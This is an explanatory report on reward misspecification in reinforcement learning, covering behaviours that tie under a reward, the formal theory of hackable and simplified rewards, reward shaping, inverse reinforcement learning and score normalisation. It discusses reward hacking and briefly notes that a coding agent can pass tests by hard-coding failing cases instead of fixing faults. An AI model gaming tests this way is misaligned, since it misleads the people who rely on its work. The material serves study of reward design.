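# Reward misspecification: when reward functions fail to distinguish between different agent behaviours

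## Rewards, scores and behaviour: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function assigns a number to each step or outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase the total. Researchers use this method to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between a reward function and what its designer wanted. In the best-known form, an agent earns a high reward by doing something useless or harmful. This report covers another form, in which two agents behave differently in a way that matters to the designer but receive the same or nearly the same total reward. Training on that reward does not favour the better agent, and comparing the totals does not show which agent is which.

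### A robot, a room and a vase

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot whose operator, Alice, asks it to go to a purple door. A vase stands in the way, and Alice forgets to tell the robot not to break it.

The robot is the agent. If the floor is a grid of squares, the state consists of the robot's square and the condition of the vase, and an action is a move to a neighbouring square. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Two agents behave differently if their policies lead to different actions or different states. The simplest reward function for Alice's request gives 1 when the robot arrives at the door and 0 at every other step.

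One attempt from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of the rewards in it is the return, or episode reward. Where chance plays a part, the return of a policy means its expected value, the average over a very large number of episodes. Many designers also discount, which means that they multiply each reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the straight path to the door takes six steps and runs over the vase, while the shortest path around it takes eight steps on either side. The table gives the returns for four reward functions that a designer might plausibly write.

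| Reward function | Straight, vase broken | Round the left | Round the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the door, no discounting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 at the door, γ = 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.932 | 0.932 |
| 1 at the door, −0.1 per step, no discounting | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 at the door, −0.5 for breaking the vase, γ = 0.99 | 0.461 | 0.932 | 0.932 |

Only the last of these ranks the careful routes highest. When Shah and colleagues simulated such a room with a reward only for reaching the door, the robot that was optimal for that reward walked over the vase. They argue that such agents are indifferent to anything the designer leaves out of the reward, and that the list of things *not* to do is much longer than the list of things to do. They also built an extreme case, an orchard in which the specified reward was zero everywhere, so every policy was equally optimal, including harvesting apples and standing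 still.

Raw returns are hard to compare between tasks, so researchers often rescale them into a normalised episode reward:

normalised reward = (G − G_low) / (G_high − G_low)

G_low is usually the return of a random or worst agent, and G_high that of an expert or best one. If a robot that wanders at random earns 0.10 under the second reward function in the table, the vase-breaking route has a normalised reward of 1.00 and the careful routes have 0.98.

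The reference points vary from paper to paper. Shah and colleagues divide the true reward a robot obtains by the reward the optimal policy would obtain. *Habitats* (2026), a framework in which agents and their reward functions evolve together, uses the lowest and highest returns among the current policies as its reference points, separately for each reward function. If all the policies tie, each gets 0 by convention, and a reader who did not know this could mistake the tie for universal failure.

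### The objective, the reward and the benchmark score

Discussions of "the score" easily confuse three things. The task objective is what the designer wants, whether or not it is written down, such as for the robot to reach the door and leave the room intact. The reward function is what the agent is trained to maximise. The benchmark score measures how well the trained agent does on a benchmark, for instance by the share of test episodes in which the robot reaches the door.

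*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods that use language models to write reward functions, illustrates the distinction with a robot arm. The objective is to pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The reward adds up separate terms for reaching, lifting and holding, which let the arm learn before it has completed the task. The benchmark score is the rate of successful holds, so eight successes in ten episodes give a score of 0.8. This score can still miss part of what people want. Human raters in the paper also judge how natural a movement looks, and the paper's example of a 2 out of 5 is an arm that completes the hold but jerks repeatedly.

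The separation of reward from score goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, who borrowed the word "fitness" from evolution for the quantity by which a designer judges an agent's whole history. They defined the optimal reward function as the one whose use in learning produces the highest expected fitness:

r* = argmax E[F(h)], taken over the available reward functions r

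Here h is the history of an agent that learns under r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The definition does not require r* to resemble F, and in Singh and colleagues' experiments it did not. A simulated animal lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each step on which it was not hungry added one to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but the animal could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Rewarding only the absence of hunger did very poorly. The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it penalised thirst, which the fitness function ignored. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone also penalised thirst.

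So a reward can work better when it differs from the score. However, many researchers use the same number to train an agent and to grade it. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) found this practice among researchers who build agents to defend simulated computer networks. In the usual simulators, the attacker and the defender both move within one time step, and the program calculates the reward at the end of it. If the attacker takes over a machine and the defender cleans it up before that calculation, the reward is the same as if the intrusion had never happened. For grading only, Bates and colleagues replaced this reward with the number of compromised machines in the middle of the step or at its end, whichever is larger. A step with three compromised machines in the middle and two at the end scores 3. The new score does not depend on the reward used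 in training, so they could use it to compare agents trained on different rewards. Calculating it requires access to the simulator's internal state, and nobody has that kind of access to a real network under attack.

### When a score does not identify a behaviour

*Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) argues that AI agents need behavioural tests as well as performance scores. It starts with two human negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Behavioural scientists call this equifinality, meaning that different paths lead to the same end point, so the end point alone does not reveal the path.

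Their definition is short. Let M be a metric that assigns a value to each policy, and let φ be a behavioural property, meaning a feature of how an agent acts that matters to the designer. If there are two policies π_A and π_B such that

M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B),

then M does not identify φ. In the first row of the table, M is the return and φ is whether the vase survives. The straight route and the left-hand route both have M = 1, and they differ in φ.

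Whether a return identifies a property depends on the property. The same return does identify whether the robot reached the door. It also depends on the policies under consideration, since in a room without a vase, no two policies can differ in what they do to one. A single pair of policies is enough to establish non-identification, so the claim is weaker than it may sound. A metric can fail to identify a property and still correlate with it across most agents trained in practice.

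Exact equality is rare outside pass-or-fail scores, so the definition needs a tolerance. Two policies are in a near-tie if |M(π_A) − M(π_B)| ≤ ε for some small ε, and the near-tie conceals something if their values of φ differ by enough to matter. The right ε depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying them all by 100 turns the gap of 0.019 in the second row of the table into 1.9 without changing what the robot does. It also depends on who or what uses the score. A person reading a results table would probably treat 0.98 and 1.00 as equal, but a perfect optimiser would always choose the higher score and so break the vase every time.

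Cherep and colleagues argue that how an agent works matters even when outcomes are identical. Whatever one thinks of the ethics, it is often the best evidence about the agent's results once conditions change. This seems right for the robot, whose policy of driving straight at the door works only until something blocks the path. They also address the objection that a good enough reward is all an agent needs to become intelligent, replying that this is a claim about learning. Even if it is true, the reward total does not show how the agent gets its results or how it will act elsewhere.

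### Harmless ties, wrong rankings and noisy tests

The left-hand and right-hand routes have equal returns in every row of the table, so the return does not identify the side on which the robot passes. This tie is harmless because Alice does not care about the side. Whether a tie is harmful depends on the task objective and cannot be determined from the returns alone. If a dog were sleeping on the left, the same tie would be harmful, even though every number in the table would be unchanged.

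A reward function can also rank the worse behaviour higher. Designers often add a small penalty per step to discourage dawdling, and in the third row that penalty gives the vase-breaking route twice the return of the careful ones. Singh and colleagues found the same fault in some of their 3,240 candidate reward functions, which made the absence of thirst so valuable that the animal kept drinking and did not eat often enough. Better optimisation reliably makes the behaviour worse when the ranking is wrong, whereas a tie leaves the choice to something other than the reward, such as the agent's starting point or luck. The second row of the table involves both problems, because it ranks the worse behaviour higher but only by a tiny margin.

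A test can be too short to show a difference between two policies even when the reward function distinguishes them. Suppose a robot receives 1 for reaching the door and −0.5 for breaking a vase, without discounting. Two robots always reach the door, but one breaks the vase in 2% of episodes and the other in 10%, so their expected returns are 0.99 and 0.95. In a test of ten episodes each, there is a better than one in four chance that neither robot breaks anything and both score 1. Over 1,000 episodes each, the gap of 0.04 is more than seven times its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in the measured gap. Bates and colleagues ran tests on that scale, with 25 separate training runs for each setting, 1,000 episodes for each final policy, and confidence intervals around the results. Running more episodes solves this problem, but it doesn't help with the intrusions that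 the network defender cleans up before the reward calculation, because information about them never enters the reward.

### Why designers leave ties in place

Trying to remove every tie would be a mistake. A designer usually knows what the agent should achieve but has only a rough idea of the best way to achieve it. Rewarding intermediate steps trains the agent to follow that rough idea, so a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when that loses the game. If the reward covers only the goal, all the ways of reaching it tie, and the agent can find one the designer had not thought of.

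Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) formalise this idea in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A task is what the designer has in mind before writing any reward, and it can be specified as a set of acceptable policies. In the strict version, a reward function expresses the task if all acceptable policies have the same return and every other policy has a lower one. In the looser version, the acceptable policies may have different returns, provided that each is within ε of the best return and higher than that of every unacceptable policy. The looser version suits near-ties, such as those under the last reward function in the table, where a ten-step detour earns 0.914, slightly less than the eight-step routes and far more than a route that breaks the vase. If Alice is happy with any of these detours, the small differences do no harm.

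Abel and colleagues also point to ties between behaviours that are not optimal. In a standard textbook grid with a goal square and a fire square, the instruction to reach the goal as fast as possible identifies the best behaviour but does not distinguish walking into the fire from staying at the start. Alice's first reward function has the same gap, because it gives 0 both to a robot that never moves and to one that smashes the vase and then gets stuck. These ties matter because training often stops before the agent reaches optimal behaviour.

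Language models provide a large-scale example of deliberate ties. For mathematics and coding problems, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training on two equally weighted, rule-based rewards, one for a correct result and one for the required format. A program compares the final mathematical answer with the known one, or runs the submitted code against prepared test cases. Any line of reasoning that ends in the right answer in the right format earns the same reward. The developers chose not to use a learned model to score the reasoning because they had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking, in which an agent raises its reward by behaviour that does not serve the objective. In coding, however, Cherep and colleagues note that an agent can pass every test either by repairing the underlying fault or by hard-coding the failing cases.

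Bates and colleagues measured this trade-off in two network-defence simulators. In the simpler one, they compared an elaborate reward, with penalties for each compromised machine and for various defensive actions, with a bare reward that gave 1 for every step on which no machine was compromised. Averaged over networks of 2 to 50 machines, agents trained on the elaborate reward let 6.21 machines be compromised at a time, against 2.69 for the bare one. In the second, more realistic simulator, the gap was smaller, at 1.41 for the elaborate reward and 1.29 for the bare one. Agents trained on the bare reward also made less use of the "restore" action, which is best used sparingly, even though their reward did not penalise it. However, they allowed 0.28 successful attacks on the operational server per episode, compared with 0.03 under the elaborate reward.

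A third reward, which gave −1 only when every machine was lost, did worst in the simpler simulator, with an average of 10.29. It scores a defender that loses all but one machine the same as a defender that loses none, and the agent receives a signal less often as it improves. Bates and colleagues do not recommend bare rewards for every task. Theirs worked partly because each episode begins with the network at or near the desired state, so the agent encounters the reward from the start.

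## Why one number cannot separate all behaviours

Ties like those in the robot example follow from how the return is calculated. A short derivation shows which policies must tie under a given reward function and which changes to the reward can separate them.

### From behaviour to return

Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, and R(s, a) for the reward for taking action a in state s. If the reward also depends on the state that comes next, R(s, a) stands for its average over the possible next states. Then

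J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

To find the expected reward at step t, take every pair of a state and an action, multiply its reward by the probability that it occurs at that step, and add up the results. The same pair can occur at many different steps, so the next move is to collect all its terms:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · η_π(s, a), summed over all pairs (s, a)

η_π(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(s_t = s, a_t = a), summed over all steps t

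The policy's occupancy measure, η_π, measures how often, with discounting, the agent takes each action in each state. If R and η_π are written as lists of numbers in the same order, the return is their inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the calculation of a policy's expected return in two stages. The first turns the policy into an occupancy measure without using the reward. The second applies the reward, a linear step that reduces the occupancy measure to one number and loses most of the information about behaviour.

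Two policies A and B therefore tie exactly when

R · (η_A − η_B) = 0,

which means that the difference between their occupancy measures is orthogonal to the reward. The agents may spend their time in quite different places. They tie as long as the gains and losses, weighted by the reward, cancel out.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that with |S| states and |A| actions, occupancy measures can vary in |S|(|A| − 1) independent directions. With 50 states and four actions, there are 150 directions. The return depends on only one of them, so an agent that uses every action some of the time can change its behaviour in the 149 others and keep the same return. With a different reward function, the return would depend on a different direction, but there would still be 149 that don't affect it.

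An agent that never randomises has finitely many policies in a finite environment, so a designer could in principle choose rewards that give every distinct occupancy measure its own return. But some of the gaps between returns would be tiny. A robot that makes twenty moves with four options each has about 1.1 trillion possible sequences. If each move earns between 0 and 1, every return lies between 0 and 20, so at least two sequences have returns less than 2 × 10⁻¹¹ apart.

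### The vase calculation

Suppose a robot can take two routes to a door, each four steps long. Route A runs through a vase and route B runs past it. The reward depends on three features: the number of steps, whether the robot reaches the door, and whether it breaks the vase. Route A has the feature totals (4, 1, 1) and route B has (4, 1, 0).

The designer gives these features the weights (−1, 10, 0), so the reward is −1 for each step, 10 for the door and 0 for the vase. Alice's real preferences correspond to the weights (−1, 10, −5). The undiscounted returns are as follows.

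| Behaviour | Feature totals | Designer's weights | Alice's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A, vase broken | (4, 1, 1) | 6 | 1 |
| Route B, vase intact | (4, 1, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| Route B with one extra step | (5, 1, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Route B, but gives up after four steps in 1% of episodes | (4, 0.99, 0) | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Always gives up after four steps | (4, 0, 0) | −4 | −4 |

The difference between routes A and B is (0, 0, 1), and its inner product with the reward weights (−1, 10, 0) is 0, so both routes get the same reward. Raising the reward for the door to 100 or the penalty for a step to 3 does not change that, because only a non-zero weight on the vase can separate the two routes.

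One extra step on route B turns the tie into a wrong ranking. The designer's reward is now 6 for breaking the vase and 5 for sparing it, although Alice values the outcomes at 1 and 5. In general, the penalty for breaking the vase has to exceed the reward lost on the detour. A penalty of 5 protects the vase if the detour takes up to four extra steps. At five there is a tie, and at six the robot does better by breaking the vase. That is a fault unless Alice would give up the vase to save six steps.

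Feature totals are a coarser summary than the occupancy measure. If the vase stood in the middle of the room, the routes to its left and right would both have the totals (4, 1, 0). No choice of weights on these three features could separate them, though a reward attached to individual squares could. So when a designer builds a reward from a few features, the choice of features makes some behaviours tie regardless of the weights.

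### Behaviour that no reward on states and actions can separate

Policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under every reward function defined on states and actions, because expected return depends on a policy only through its occupancy measure. Two policies can share an occupancy measure when they differ only in states that neither reaches. If the kitchen door is shut throughout training, a robot that would smash plates in the kitchen has the same occupancy measure as one that would wash them. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem does not arise for policies that visit every state with positive probability, because the occupancy measure then determines what the agent does in every state.

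That result covers policies that depend on the current state alone. An agent with a memory can behave differently from one without and still have the same occupancy measure. Suppose a robot passes two pillars in a row and returns to the middle of the corridor between them. One robot tosses a coin at the start and passes both pillars on the same side. Another tosses a new coin at each pillar. Both go left half the time at each pillar, so their occupancy measures are equal. If Alice wants the robot to keep to one side on each trip, no reward for individual squares and moves can express this. The designer would have to add information to the state, such as which side the robot chose first.

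Agents that act identically in one environment can still differ in ways that matter when the environment changes. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several neural networks to imitate the same expert data, then used a formal verification tool to find networks that visited the same states and chose the same actions there. Some of these networks relied on different inputs, such as fuel level rather than position. No reward in the original environment can distinguish such networks. Gross and colleagues found that combining them could be more robust than using any one of them after the environment changed.

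### Hackable pairs and simplifications

A designer might accept some ties and hope that the reward never ranks a worse behaviour above a better one. Skalse and colleagues examined when this is possible. They compared a proxy reward, which is used in training, with a true reward, which captures the task objective exactly. In the table, the designer's weights are the proxy and Alice's weights are the true reward.

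A pair of reward functions is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

One reward is hackable with respect to another if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Route A and the lengthened route B are such a pair, so the designer's reward is hackable with respect to Alice's. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, even if one strictly prefers a policy where the other has a tie.

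A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same return. Such a reward is unhackable because it ranks no policy above another and so can't reverse any ranking, but it is useless for training.

A simplification is a proxy that keeps all the ties of the true reward and turns at least one strict preference into a tie, without reversing any. Suppose the robot can only take the four-step routes A or B, or give up after four steps. The returns for these three policies are 1, 6 and −4 under Alice's reward, and 6, 6 and −4 under the designer's. The designer's reward is therefore a simplification of Alice's on these policies. It ties routes A and B, although Alice prefers B, and still ranks both above giving up.

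Skalse and colleagues give a second example, a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is a simplification. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and 1 for cleaning only the kitchen, while the true values are 2.5 and 3. Leaving rooms out of the proxy may or may not make it hackable. When every room is worth 1, a proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together.

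Removing one distinction while keeping the rest is also hard. Suppose the owner says the attic does not matter as long as the other two rooms are clean. Because the return is a sum over rooms, the reward for the attic must be 0. The robot is then indifferent to the attic even when the attic is the only room it could clean.

### What happens once policies can randomise

The simplification in the vase example stops working if the robot can act at random. A robot that follows route B but gives up in 1% of episodes earns 5.9 under the designer's reward, slightly less than the 6 for always breaking the vase. Under Alice's weights, it also earns 5.9, but always breaking the vase earns only 1. The designer's reward therefore ties routes A and B but ranks a slight variation of B below A, which is the reverse of Alice's ranking.

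If the careful robot gives up with probability q, its behaviour scores 6 − 10q under both rewards. For any q between 0 and 0.5, this is below route A's score under the designer's reward but above it under Alice's. The tied routes differ by 5 under Alice's reward, so the careful robot is still better for her as long as unreliability lowers its score by less than 5. Trained agents are usually imperfect, so a designer who finds a harmful tie should expect wrong rankings among slightly imperfect versions of the tied policies.

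At q = 0.5, the unreliable robot and the robot that always breaks the vase are both worth 1 to Alice, so even a perfectly accurate reward gives them the same value.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all randomised policies in any finite environment, two non-trivial reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. The only simplifications on this set are therefore trivial. The paper's abstract gives a stronger version, in which one of the two rewards must be constant, but the theorem also allows non-constant rewards with the same ranking.

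The proof relies on the linearity of the return:

1. Pick a policy that takes every action with some positive probability. Small changes to its action probabilities can move its occupancy measure a little way in any of the available directions.
2. The policies that tie with it under the first reward lie on a flat surface through this point, and those that tie with it under the second reward lie on another. If the two surfaces differ, they cross and divide the surrounding space into four wedges. In two of these wedges, one return rises while the other falls, so the pair is hackable.
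3. An unhackable pair must therefore have the same surface at this point. Because returns are linear, the tie surfaces elsewhere are parallel to it, so the two rewards have all their ties in common. They must also increase in the same direction, since otherwise they would disagree about every pair that isn't tied.

The theorem still applies when the set contains only good policies, those within some ε of the best return, however small ε is. This is because some policies in the set can still be varied slightly in every direction without leaving it. In the vase example, the robot that breaks the vase and the careful robot with the 1% failure rate are both within 0.1 of the designer's maximum. The theorem also applies to nearly deterministic policies, which choose one action with high probability in each state.

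A single reversed pair of policies makes two rewards hackable, even if no training algorithm would ever produce those policies. The result therefore doesn't show how often hacking happens. The definition also counts reversals in either direction, although a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return is often of little concern. Skalse and colleagues observe that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They suggest a looser definition that counts a reversal only if the true returns differ by more than some tolerance. This would exclude many reversals, but almost certainly not the one in the vase example, where the true returns differ by 4.9 and the best possible true return is 6.

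Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to a reward for everything people care about. They recommend training a policy on learned rewards in a controlled setting, then validating it before deployment. This seems reasonable, although the theorem alone does not show how often validation would find a problem.

### The exceptions for limited sets of policies

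With a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, there is usually a proxy that creates a tie without reversing any ranking. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. All returns change continuously, so two policies must tie before their ranking can reverse. The reward at the first such tie is unhackable with respect to the original but not equivalent to it. In the vase example, as the weight on the vase rises from −5 to 0, the return of route A rises from 1 to 6 and ties with that of route B. Any positive weight wrongly ranks route A above route B.

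The path from a reward to its opposite must avoid trivial rewards, which is possible if the set contains at least three policies whose occupancy measures do not all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues state the result for any finite set with two different occupancy measures, but two policies are not enough, because a reward that ties the only two policies is trivial.

Finding a simplification is harder because it must also preserve every existing tie. If the true reward has no ties on the set, the same construction works. More varied ties leave fewer directions in which the reward can change. Skalse and colleagues give an exact test that counts these directions.

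Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and each action simply selects the next state. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and γ is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies. Write J₀₁ for the return of the policy that chooses action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1, and likewise for the others. There are 24 strict orderings of four policies, but reward functions can produce only 12 of them. The reason is that whatever the reward, the four returns satisfy

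2J₀₀ + 2J₁₁ = 3J₀₁ + J₁₀.

The equation comes from the occupancy measures, which all lie in one plane. It limits which distinctions a designer can give up, even in an environment this small. For the ordering J₀₀ < J₀₁ < J₁₁ < J₁₀, a designer can make the lowest two equal, for example with a reward function that gives the returns 1, 1, 3 and 5. But the designer cannot make the middle two equal without making all four equal. If J₀₁ and J₁₁ both equal x, the equation makes J₀₀ the average of x and J₁₀. If J₁₀ is larger than x, then J₀₀ is also larger than x, but it is supposed to be the lowest.

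Some infinite sets also allow simplifications. Suppose the robot may choose at random between routes A and B but may not mix either route with giving up. The designer's reward then gives 6 to every mixture of the two routes and −4 to giving up. This agrees with Alice's ranking, except that it treats all mixtures of the two routes as equal. The simplification fails only when the set also includes mixtures of route B with giving up. Whether a simplification exists therefore depends on which kinds of imperfect behaviour are possible, and a designer rarely controls that in training.

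### Reward changes that never break a tie

Some natural changes to a reward function do not break a harmful tie between the returns of two behaviours. For example, multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so equal returns remain equal.

A less obvious case is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced as a safe way to add guidance to a reward. Shaping means giving the agent extra rewards along the way so that it learns faster. In the potential-based form, the designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives the extra reward

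γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In the discounted sum of the shaping terms, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes if the task continues forever with discounting and the potential is bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it is the same for every policy from a given start state, so shaping shifts all returns equally and preserves the differences between them, including ties.

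Suppose the potential in the vase room is minus the distance to the door, without discounting. Shaping then adds 1 for each step towards the door and subtracts 1 for each step away from it. Both four-step routes gain 4 in total, so they tie at 10 instead of 6, and walking back and forth gains nothing. If the designer instead gave a bonus of 3 for each step closer and no penalty for stepping back, each pair of steps back and forth would add 3 in bonuses and lose 2 in ordinary step penalties. The robot could then accumulate reward forever without reaching the door. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that do not have the potential-based form.

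Suppose a designer tries to protect the vase by setting Φ = −5 in every state where it is broken. The robot loses 5 when it breaks the vase. However, the usual rule gives the final state of an episode a potential of 0, so the robot gains 5 on the last move and its total is the same as on the careful route. If the designer leaves the final potential at −5, the robot no longer regains the 5 and the careful route has the higher total, but the extra reward is now simply a penalty on the final state. *PhysEDA* (2026), which applies shaping to the placement of components on a chip, contains a case of this kind. Every episode starts from an empty layout, and the total shaping reward depends only on the finished one.

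*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). In a task that never ends, this affects all policies equally. In episodes that end, the potential is not 0 at the end, so the constant can change which policy is best. In the first robot example, the step penalty of −0.1 turned a three-way tie into a preference for the shorter route through the vase.

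These guarantees also assume that the potential stays fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods whose added rewards adapt to the state of training or to new information. For these methods, optimality guarantees depend on further conditions.

For a fixed environment without a final step, Skalse and Abate give the complete list of reward changes that preserve the ranking of all policies. These are positive scaling, potential-based shaping, and redistribution of reward between possible next states. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 2 for reaching them have the same effect on expected returns as rewards of 1 and 1. Skalse and Abate also construct distances between reward functions that are zero exactly when the functions rank all policies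 the same way.

A change outside this list may still leave routes A and B tied. Raising the reward for the door from 10 to 20 alters some rankings. A 15-step route to the door used to earn −5, less than giving up after four steps, and now earns 5. But routes A and B both rise from 6 to 16. To separate two tied policies, the change in the reward must have a non-zero inner product with the difference between their occupancy measures. Here, that requires a term that depends on the vase.

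### The reverse ambiguity: from behaviour to reward

So far we have assumed that the reward is known and asked which behaviours it fails to separate. In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward is unknown, and an algorithm tries to infer it from the observed behaviour of an agent, often a human expert. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

A reward of zero everywhere, like the one in the orchard example, always fits the expert's behaviour, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identified this degeneracy as a key issue. More informative rewards are ambiguous too. If an expert walks round the vase when both routes take four steps, the weight on the vase could be −0.01, −5 or −500. It could even be 0, if the expert is indifferent and happened to choose that route.

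*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much different kinds of observation reveal about a reward function, assuming unlimited data. A perfectly optimal expert reveals which actions are best in each state but not how much worse the others are. An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more. In a common model called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's value minus that of the best action and β measures how reliably the expert chooses well. With β = 1 and a vase worth 5, the expert takes the careful route about 148 times for each time they break the vase. If the vase were worth 1, the ratio would be about 2.7. An observer who knows β can therefore calculate the vase's value from how often the expert breaks it.

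In this model, the only remaining ambiguity comes from potential-based shaping and redistribution between next states, and neither affects the ranking of policies. This result depends heavily on the expert's mistakes following the assumed formula. Human mistakes probably don't follow it, so the extra information is less reliable than the theorem might suggest.

This ambiguity is often harmless if the inferred reward is used only to find an optimal policy in the same environment, but it can cause errors when the environment changes. Suppose an algorithm infers a vase weight of −1 from experts in rooms with two equally short routes. This weight reproduces their behaviour perfectly. In a new room where the careful route takes three extra steps, the inferred reward gives 5 for breaking the vase and 3 for avoiding it, whereas the correct weight of −5 gives 1 and 3. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and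 colleagues prove much more generally that if the inferred reward can depend on the next state, and actions have different effects in the new environment, the original observations may place almost no constraint on the reward where those effects differ.

Observing the expert in more than one environment can help narrow down the reward. If an expert who never makes mistakes accepts a detour of four extra steps to save the vase but refuses one of six, the vase must be worth between four and six steps to them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that for experts who randomise in a particular way, observations under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity.

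## How scaling and averaging shrink real differences

Sometimes a reward function separates two behaviours only slightly, and the difference is lost when researchers process the rewards or scores. They rescale returns to compare tasks, clip rewards to keep training stable, cap scores and average over episodes. These steps are useful, but they can make agents that behave differently look alike.

### Two ways to normalise

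One common way to normalise a return uses a random agent and an expert as the reference points. *D4RL* (2020), a benchmark for agents that learn from recorded data, puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (G − G_random) / (G_expert − G_random)

Researchers still use this formula, for example in *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), but the "expert" varies. *ANO* (2026), which tests a training algorithm on several benchmarks, uses human scores as the expert scores for Atari games and another trained agent's scores for simulated robots.

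The other common choice is min-max normalisation, which takes the lowest and highest returns in a set of agents, as *Habitats* does:

score = (G − G_min) / (G_max − G_min)

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) turned Atari games into a test platform and used a set of 37 simple agents, some of which just repeated one action.

Both formulas subtract a constant and divide by a positive number, so neither can change the order of the agents. The gap between two agents shrinks or grows with the range:

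normalised gap = (G_A − G_B) / (G_high − G_low)

Scaling scores by a wide reference range can make a real difference look negligible. According to the reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), a human beats a random agent by 12 points in Boxing and by about 69,500 in Private Eye, so a 10-point gap is 83% of the range in Boxing and 0.014% in Private Eye. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference scores of −280 and 12,135, so a raw gap of 100 becomes 0.8 on the 100-point scale.

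When the range of scores is narrow, min-max normalisation can instead magnify noise. Suppose three copies of the same robot average 1,000.0, 1,000.1 and 1,000.3 in a test, and the differences are due only to chance. Their normalised scores are 0, 0.33 and 1. If the set also includes a robot that falls over immediately and earns 20, all three copies score 1.00 after rounding.

If every agent has the same return, the min-max formula gives 0/0, so *Habitats* scores such ties as 0 by convention. The framework measures quality by averaging each policy's normalised score on its own reward. A reward on which all policies do equally well therefore lowers this average, even if they all do perfectly. To count distinct behaviours, the framework rounds normalised scores to one decimal place and merges identical profiles. Policies that score 0.98 and 1.00 on one reward then count as the same unless another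 reward separates them.

### A robot that stands and a robot that walks

Suppose a designer wants a robot to walk. An episode has 1,000 time steps, and the robot earns 1 for each time step it stays upright and 0.02 for each time step it walks. One robot stands still for the whole episode and another walks throughout. A random agent falls after 20 time steps without walking.

| Agent | Upright reward | Walking reward | Return | Normalised return |
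|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Standing | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.98 |
| Walking | 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 | 1.00 |

If we set the random agent's score to 0 and the walking robot's to 1, the standing robot scores (1,000 − 20) / (1,020 − 20) = 0.98. The standing robot never took a step, but a reader who saw only the last column would probably think it had almost mastered walking.

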